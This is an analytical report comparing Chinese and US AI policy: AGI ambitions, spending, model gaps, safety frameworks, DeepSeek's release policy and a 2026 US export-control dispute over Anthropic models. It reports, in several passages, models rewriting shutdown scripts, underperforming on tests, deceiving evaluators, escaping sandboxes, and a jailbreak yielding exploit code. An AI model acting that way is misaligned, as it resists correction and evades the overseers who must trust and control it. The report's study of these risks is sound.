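Qian's account also leaves it less clear than Johnson's whether officials are influencing scientists or the reverse. She describes scientists who already wanted AGI and who describe their work in AI Plus terms because officials reward it. Some of their ideas later appeared in official policy. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued in 2024 for combining generalist and specialist models, and the 2026 plan promotes both general-purpose and industry-specific models. The similarity doesn't prove that officials borrowed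 from Zhou, but the order of events is at least as consistent with scientists influencing officials as with officials directing scientists.

DeepSeek is a good test of whether the state is directing AGI development, because it is the company most openly devoted to AGI. Before its first outside funding round, some people speculated that China's main state chip fund would lead it. The South China Morning Post reported that Liang instead became the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, nearly half the total. In the leaked transcript, he says the government "won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, given the Party's power over any Chinese company. It also reports, citing the leaked minutes, that Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies.

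Liang also complains in the transcript that too many Chinese companies build foundation models, which spreads resources thinly. A government racing to build AGI would probably have concentrated chips and engineers in a few laboratories. If the leak is genuine, it is evidence against a centrally directed race, though it does not rule out the looser support that Chinese AI companies clearly receive.

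### Spending on infrastructure

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 at $650 billion. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) gives roughly $700 billion for American companies as a whole. 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba together spent 131.9 billion yuan, or a little under $20 billion, in the third quarter. The four American companies would spend an average of about $160 billion a quarter in 2026, about eight times as much in total and four times as much per company.

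This comparison is rough, partly because it leaves out ByteDance. The combined Chinese figure also implies about 81 billion yuan for Tencent, whereas Tencent's finance chief reported payments of 63.6 billion, according to CFi.CN's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026). Both sides' totals include spending on ordinary cloud services, so they don't show how much of the money is for AGI.

The gap moderately favours the Brookings reading. A government set on reaching AGI first could have covered part of the difference. The closest China has come is a reported plan for up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies for chip companies, which would help a long AGI programme and a country that wants its own chips for cars and factories equally.

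The companies' plans depend heavily on supply. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 percent in a year, although more cash left the company than came in. But Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower its long-term computing targets because rules on computing were changing around the world, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Alibaba expects its heaviest spending in 2027 and early 2028. Tencent expects its spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then probably fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Tencent expects equipment to be cheaper by then, so a smaller budget would not necessarily mean less ambition.

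### The gap between the best models

Chinese models should be falling further behind the frontier if their developers have no interest in reaching it. Estimates of the gap depend on which models are compared and which tests are used. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index and compares open-weight models with closed ones. The Decoder reports a comparison of Chinese and American models on the same index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

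| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |

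The larger lag on private tests suggests that public tests overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers can prepare for them. According to a Brookings discussion, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in the summer of 2026, came closer to the American frontier than many people in Washington had expected. CAISI published only a preliminary comparison and based its estimate of the model's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. By September, most of the experts VandeHei spoke to put the gap at about six months.

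A later article in The Wire China cites Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to argue that people were wrong to think Chinese laboratories had little interest in the frontier. That seems right about the laboratories, but the gap of several months reveals little about what the state intends. A successful follower would also have such a gap, and some of the catching up may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Brookings considers it only part of the explanation, since Chinese laboratories also publish innovations of their own.

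### What China's leaders expect

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Derek Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Xi sees AI mainly as a way to improve many other industries. Sheehan says AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most, but he does not think they judge each new development by whether it brings AGI closer, which Americans tend to do.

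Chan finds that people in the two countries also differ over what would happen to the country that reaches AGI second. American officials often fear that the first country to reach AGI will gain an advantage that no rival can overcome. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a meeting in Beijing that once someone has proved that a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better. Someone who believes this has little reason to sacrifice other goals to be first. The belief would be a serious mistake if self-improving AI let the leader advance faster than followers could copy its work.

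Even Liang does not seem to be racing in that sense. In the leaked transcript, he expects AI to speed up AI research but agrees that AGI will arrive without a critical point. According to ChinaTalk's analysis of the minutes, he assumes that the United States will keep its lead in capability for now while China makes AI cheap.

China's leaders have heard the case for AGI. Zheng Nanning, of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Qian reports that Zheng thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense and respond to its physical and social surroundings. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, discussed an "intelligence explosion", though some readers took this as the journal's own view. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but has not made it the centre of its plans. The public record supports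 her conclusion, and there is no good evidence so far that leaders would give up growth, employment or political control to get AGI first.

### What outsiders can and cannot know

However, the Politburo publishes short summaries of its meetings and no minutes, so outsiders know that Zheng gave a briefing but not who agreed with it or what anyone decided afterwards. A commitment to explore general AI could be a compromise between believers and doubters, or a phrase that nobody at the meeting cared much about.

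Counting references to AGI does not settle whether China is racing to build it, because people in China have reasons to use the term both too much and too little. City officials apply it to chatbots that answer questions at government offices. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, on the other hand, described a system that trains on records of its own work and had found more than 100 new model designs in two days. Qian considers this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, but the institute never used that phrase and presented the system in terms of AI Plus. The leak may also make companies more careful about what they tell investors.

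China could have a secret AGI programme. Chan thinks this is unlikely because officials and state institutes discuss general AI openly, and the government lets company founders do the same. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a government can discuss some research and hide the rest. A programme large enough to compete with American companies would be harder to hide because it would need so many chips and so much electricity.

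Chan therefore watches what Beijing does. In February 2026 he wrote that he would reconsider if Beijing rushed to import as many American chips as it could, took over data centres from companies such as Alibaba to pool their computing power, or turned against open-weight models to protect a lead. It had done none of these at the time.

Pooled computing would be the most informative change, because it would impose large costs on companies that the government otherwise wants to grow. The other two are easier to misread. Beijing could limit chip imports because it wants an AGI programme that Washington cannot cut off, which is close to Johnson's view. A company might stop publishing its models simply to earn more from them.

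Ministries and provinces are still turning the Five-Year Plan into detailed programmes. Johnson's reading would be weaker if those programmes dropped general AI, or if BIGAI and similar institutes lost their funding. A national AGI programme with its own budget, deadline and priority access to chips would be strong evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view.

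## China's safety rules and official warnings

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which mainly checks the chatbot's output. Since 2024, Chinese officials have also warned increasingly plainly that people could lose control of AI. Most of those warnings appear in non-binding documents.

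### What a developer must do before and after release

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC issued in 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), it covers services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Providers must register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, a provider has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, deals fairly in business, respects people's rights and is transparent and reliable enough.

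A technical standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into tests with numerical thresholds. Its 31 risk categories cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The prefix GB/T means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but developers have good reason to follow it because it supplies criteria for a compulsory assessment.

The standard calls for providers to keep monitoring after release and to have a way to respond quickly when something goes wrong. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, added emergency guidelines in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of what users type and what the model produces. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement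 intensified in 2026 because of new sector rules and the requirement to label AI-generated content.

The October 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law add only general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on supervising AI security. They also endorse the use of AI in cyber defence.

Rules for AI agents address the problem of control more directly. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times (2026), *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, describes joint guidelines that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside others such as poisoned data.

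TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has revised every year since 2024, covers the widest range of dangers but has no legal force.

| Document | Force | Main subject | Dangerous capabilities or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding regulation | Content, fairness, rights, reliability | None |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Statute | Cybersecurity | General language on AI risk |
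| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | Content, fairness, rights, reliability | None |
| Emergency guidelines (2025) | Guidance | Incidents in AI services | AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models |
| Agent guidelines (2026) | Regulators' guidelines | Behaviour of agents | "Operational loss of control" |
| Safety framework (2024–2026) | Guidance | AI risks of all kinds | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

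China's rules are generally weaker for more severe dangers. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks. At present, a model could meet the content requirements even if it could copy itself to another server, because the developer has no clear legal duty to check for that.

The Interim Measures also apply only when a company offers a model to the public. If AI ever starts to improve itself rapidly, it will probably do so inside a laboratory, at a stage the registration rule does not cover.

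### How loss of control entered official documents

TC260 published its first safety framework in September 2024. In it, the committee said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. In the 2025 revision, it added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first, and it made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website later described the principle as a guard against threats to human survival.

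Between those two versions, AI risk drew attention at higher levels of China's political leadership. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Xi's remarks to the Politburo on monitoring, early warning and emergency response followed two months later.

The 15th Five-Year Plan echoed those remarks, called for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and promised to manage risk throughout an AI system's life. The previous plan had only briefly mentioned AI safety technology. But the new plan's only examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* defends this vagueness as sensible in a document that has to last five years.

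On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and welcomed the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In the official English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. He urged his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also encouraged open source and objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions.

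On 14 September, soon after Xi's speech, TC260 issued the third version of its framework under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). One principle in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats Xi's sentence about laws, monitoring and human control almost word for word, and the preface refers to the four "questions posed by our times" from his speech.

The committee also went well beyond what Xi had said. It wrote that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process escape their control. It described models altering or disabling a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately doing badly when they detected a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real systems. It called for research into shared norms on catastrophic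 risk.

The framework is still only guidance, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company, according to Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law in an interview reposted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). That gives it some practical weight, though how much depends on whether regulators do so.

### What "controllable" and "loss of control" mean

The Chinese word 可控, "controllable", is an old term with a broad meaning. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, points out in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July speech that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the last sense, a chip can be controllable because a Chinese company makes it. The word 安全 is also ambiguous, since it means both "safety" and "security".

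The term 失控 ("loss of control") is narrower. Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems that go wrong, and she knows of no earlier occasion when he applied the term specifically to AI. She still doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment in the Western safety researchers' sense of whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. An essay in the Party's theory journal, published the day before the speech, discussed human control as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. A society could lose control in that sense by relying on AI for every decision, even if the systems always followed instructions.

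Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), and DigiChina's contributors weigh the phrase differently. Arcesati takes "inherent" as a hint that Xi may be concerned about flaws in the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, pays more attention to where the phrase appeared, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech and Xi gave it a prominent place. She connects the change to Chinese models approaching the frontier and to China's wish to lead internationally, and leaves open whether it is "strategic or opportunistic". Kendra Schaefer focuses on what officials will do next, and expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

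Xi was using the regulators' terms, which TC260's frameworks help explain. According to Wen, the first version focused on inherent risks and risks in use, and the second gave more attention to secondary risks. In the third version, inherent risks arise from defects in models, algorithms, data and computing systems. Secondary risks are AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI escaping human control.

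TC260's list of "inherent" risks includes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse orders, which supports Arcesati's reading of the term. But the list also includes ordinary errors, biased training data and foreign export controls that cut China off from chips and software. An official who warns of inherent risks could therefore mean deceptive models or a shortage of American chips. The phrase "loss of control" is much better evidence of concern about AI systems themselves.

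### The safety association and the companies' pledges

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brings together some of the Chinese scientists most worried about advanced AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, describes it as China's AI safety institute and dates its founding to June 2025. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. The association hosted the session at which Chinese companies renewed their safety pledges in July 2025. Companies still register their models with government regulators, so ignoring CnAISDA's advice would not in itself break the law.

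The pledges are voluntary. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The 2025 version added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Zhang and colleagues think this phrase may refer to catastrophic misuse, though the wording hardly supports a stronger reading.

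Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had made a stronger promise in May 2024, when the three Chinese companies joined Western companies in commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese companies. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the results.

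In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more precise scheme, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before going further. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can mean restricting the model's release or even its further development. In biology, for example, a model crosses a red line if it makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread, and the framework names benchmarks for testing a model's knowledge of the subject. The framework also sets thresholds for cyberattacks and loss of control. It is voluntary and was meant as an example for other developers.

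### Yao, Zeng and Xue

Andrew Yao, who won computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks.

Zeng Yi has gone further, although he is building a general AI platform. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term, and he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he told a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

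Xue Lan, a policy scholar, has given milder public warnings. MIRI lists him among those concerned about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but it quotes him only as saying that international agreements on AI are fragmented. A statement he and Yao signed in September 2024 is better evidence of his concern. In it, an international group of experts urged governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies.

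Xue has the clearest route to influence because he chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. He and his co-authors developed "agile governance", which adjusts rules quickly and matches them to the type of risk. The State Council has used the phrase in a white paper on national security, and TC260 made it a principle of its framework. This is good evidence that officials listen to Xue about how to regulate, but not that they share his colleagues' fear of extinction.

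The timing of the September 2024 statement also suggests that it may have influenced policy. TC260 produced its draft emergency guidelines three months later, and Xi called for emergency response in April 2025. But TC260's first framework, published the same month as the statement, described loss of control, so the idea was already circulating among officials. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, is not one of the three.

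Zeng's support for slower AI development has had no visible effect. When Anthropic called for a slowdown in 2026, the state newspaper Global Times dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, and TC260's framework still lists promoting innovation as the first priority.

### Whether the warnings are only diplomacy

China's leaders may talk about loss of control because it makes them look responsible abroad. Xi gave his main warning to a foreign audience, in a speech that also advertised Chinese help for developing countries. Most of the statements in MIRI's compilation come from similar occasions, including UN briefings, the World Economic Forum in Davos, summits and a panel with an American senator. The compilation shows that Chinese officials will say these things to foreigners, which is useful for anyone planning negotiations, but it is weak evidence about what they would do at home.

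The domestic documents are harder to explain as diplomacy, because a national emergency plan and a speech to the Politburo are both instructions to officials. Regulators have also acted on some of the smaller problems that autonomous systems cause. When OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, the central authorities quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They cited data security, but the national cyber emergency centre also warned that the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. The guidelines on agents followed in May.

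But officials still put much of their effort into familiar harms. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, which *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes as a response to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, also wrote in September that American systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. In August, a Chinese official told a UN meeting that work on broader AI legislation was speeding up, but China does not yet have a comprehensive AI law.

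Chinese officials repeat the warnings to one another and have started to write guidance based on them, so the warnings are more than diplomacy. They have not yet placed much of a burden on Chinese developers, but a stricter policy on open-weight models would, because many of them depend on giving their models away.

### Limits on open-weight models

The conflict between China's promotion of AI and its warnings is most direct for open-weight models. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

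Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts were already warning in July that the rules might change. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought that Beijing was undecided. He argued that because the government can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, it must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubted that fear of dissidents would change this, because the state watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thought a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests was more likely to do so.

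On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 of these technologies and restrict the other 26, and that the revision is part of the commerce ministry's routine management of technology trade. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the proposed bans include the core technology for large models trained on key sensitive national data and for agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

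Days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that foreign users could still reach Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because the proposed controls cover technology transfer, not access to a service. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, though it was not doing so.

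This does tighten the rules, but it seems mainly meant to protect Chinese technology and state secrets. The bans that Global Times describes depend on what data a model was trained on and whom it serves, not on whether it can design a pathogen or resist shutdown. In July, Arcesati had asked whether any new limits would come from concern about alignment or about leaking know-how, and the October draft suggests the latter. Registration could still matter for safety later, because it gives officials a chance to stop a dangerous model.

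The most detailed limits that directly address loss of control have come from a company, DeepSeek. On 3 December it published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. The company's evaluators assess what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

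DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. Before releasing a model's weights, it tests the model without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters are not included with the weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a Concordia AI evaluation, published about a week before the policy, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without filters and 12 percent with them.

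DeepSeek's release rules depend on how a model compares with its rivals in each area of risk (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open-weight model once the new model passes the usual safety assessment. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model needs further analysis and approval from an internal ethics committee. If it also matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek must show that the remaining risk is well short of its red lines.

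This is a reasonable way to measure how much danger a new release adds to what anyone can already download. But the lowest tier rises whenever another company publishes a stronger model, so a careless competitor could loosen DeepSeek's rules. The committee will have at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit, and Chinese law does not yet require DeepSeek to keep this one.

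## How the US government promotes and reviews advanced AI

No federal statute requires an American company to show that a new AI model is safe before releasing it. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 intending to remove the few duties his predecessor had imposed. Seventeen months later, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and then decided which customers could try a new OpenAI model. Officials still want American companies to lead the world in AI, but they have begun to treat some models as potential weapons.

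### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The order also told the department to write rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. These requirements did not give the government power to stop a model's release.

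Earlier in 2023, leading developers had promised the Biden White House they would test their systems before public release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes Trump's later review scheme as partly a continuation of those promises.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as Mondaq notes, and three days later signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. That order led to America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which presents AI as a race for the United States to win. The plan aims to remove regulatory obstacles, speed up the building of data centres and power plants, and persuade other countries to adopt American AI. It also calls for evaluating frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for research on interpretability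 and control, because developers poorly understand how their models work.

The government gave the job of evaluating models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) soon after renaming it. The Biden administration had set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed the following year to let it test their models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the name in June 2025. He wanted the agency to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, examine foreign models, and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

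Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* presents the renaming as part of a wider shift from protecting the public against AI to using AI to strengthen the nation. The administration dropped or reversed requirements on bias, civil rights and transparency while expanding work on security.

### Where federal texts name AGI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commission wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, but Congress did not set up the programme.

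Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission also compared the mission's ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. But Genesis is an Energy Department programme that applies AI to scientific research, so it is a poor match for what the commission proposed.

Congress did adopt a more modest measure in the defence act for 2026, which requires the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee must study how AGI might be reached, what rival countries are doing to reach it, and how the US military should adopt and govern such systems. The act does not pay for an attempt to build AGI.

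Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models does not mention AGI, and his September order on "Super Intelligence" uses the ordinary legal definition of AI. US and Chinese policies on building AGI are more similar than is usually suggested. A US statute mentions AGI and China's Five-Year Plan mentions general AI, but neither text sets a budget or deadline for building it.

### What the June 2026 order sets up

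In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a small number of companies could use such models at the time, but Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that other systems would develop the same abilities and that some of their makers would not restrict them. Attackers could then find flaws much faster than defenders could repair them.

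Trump nearly turned down the resulting order. He was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the event hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead", according to PBS. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", had reportedly raised concerns too, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

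The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult. Little else changed, and BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the delay but lost the larger policy dispute. Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony.

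Much of the order concerns ordinary cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start better protecting federal computers, and the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which companies and the government find software flaws, check them and distribute fixes. The order also directs prosecutors to prioritise crimes in which someone uses AI to break into a computer.

Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to set up the model review. They first had to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, has the final say after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't run it in advance. As Reddy points out, they can only find out whether a model qualifies by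 asking the government.

A developer whose model qualifies may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days, during which the order requires protections for the company's secrets. The White House text counts the 30 days back from the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", although many summaries describe them as a delay before public release. Public release comes after the partner stage, and the order puts no time limit on that stage, so a company could comply and still wait much longer than 30 days to sell its model to everyone.

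The government and the developer jointly choose the trusted partners, who are supposed to use their early access to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers get comparable tools. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The order sets no penalty for a company that does not take part, but Levi and colleagues warn that such a company could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or becoming a trusted partner itself.

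The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. The order does not direct the agencies to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, deceive its evaluators or resist shutdown, although CAISI can examine some of these risks under separate agreements. Neither the American review nor China's content tests are designed to detect loss of control.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

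Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

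On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

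The government and Anthropic disagree about what led to the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as given by Sacks. He said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that could help make a cyber weapon work. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws.

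Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's investigation of the report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

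Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models and the tasks, while the administration has published no comparable evidence. If the tests are right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline, because they could have used a different model. The tests do not show whether Anthropic should have fixed the problem when officials first asked.

The letter's legal basis is also disputed. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has often done so to stop sales of chip technology to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, since it covered foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein believes it was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

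Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. It also relied on the idea of a "deemed export", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

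A deemed export occurs only when someone releases the technology itself. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the model's weights. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the rules didn't already cover it. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. According to the essay, this reply is weak because the department has said before that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

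The controls fit Anthropic's own foreign employees better, because some of them work directly with the model's weights. But Rozenshtein notes that a ban on those employees could keep out researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

The dispute ended without a court ruling. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless programming requests. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

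Lutnick set conditions, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic must look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. The department can reimpose the controls if the company fails to keep its commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access, along with staff and computing power to support their work.

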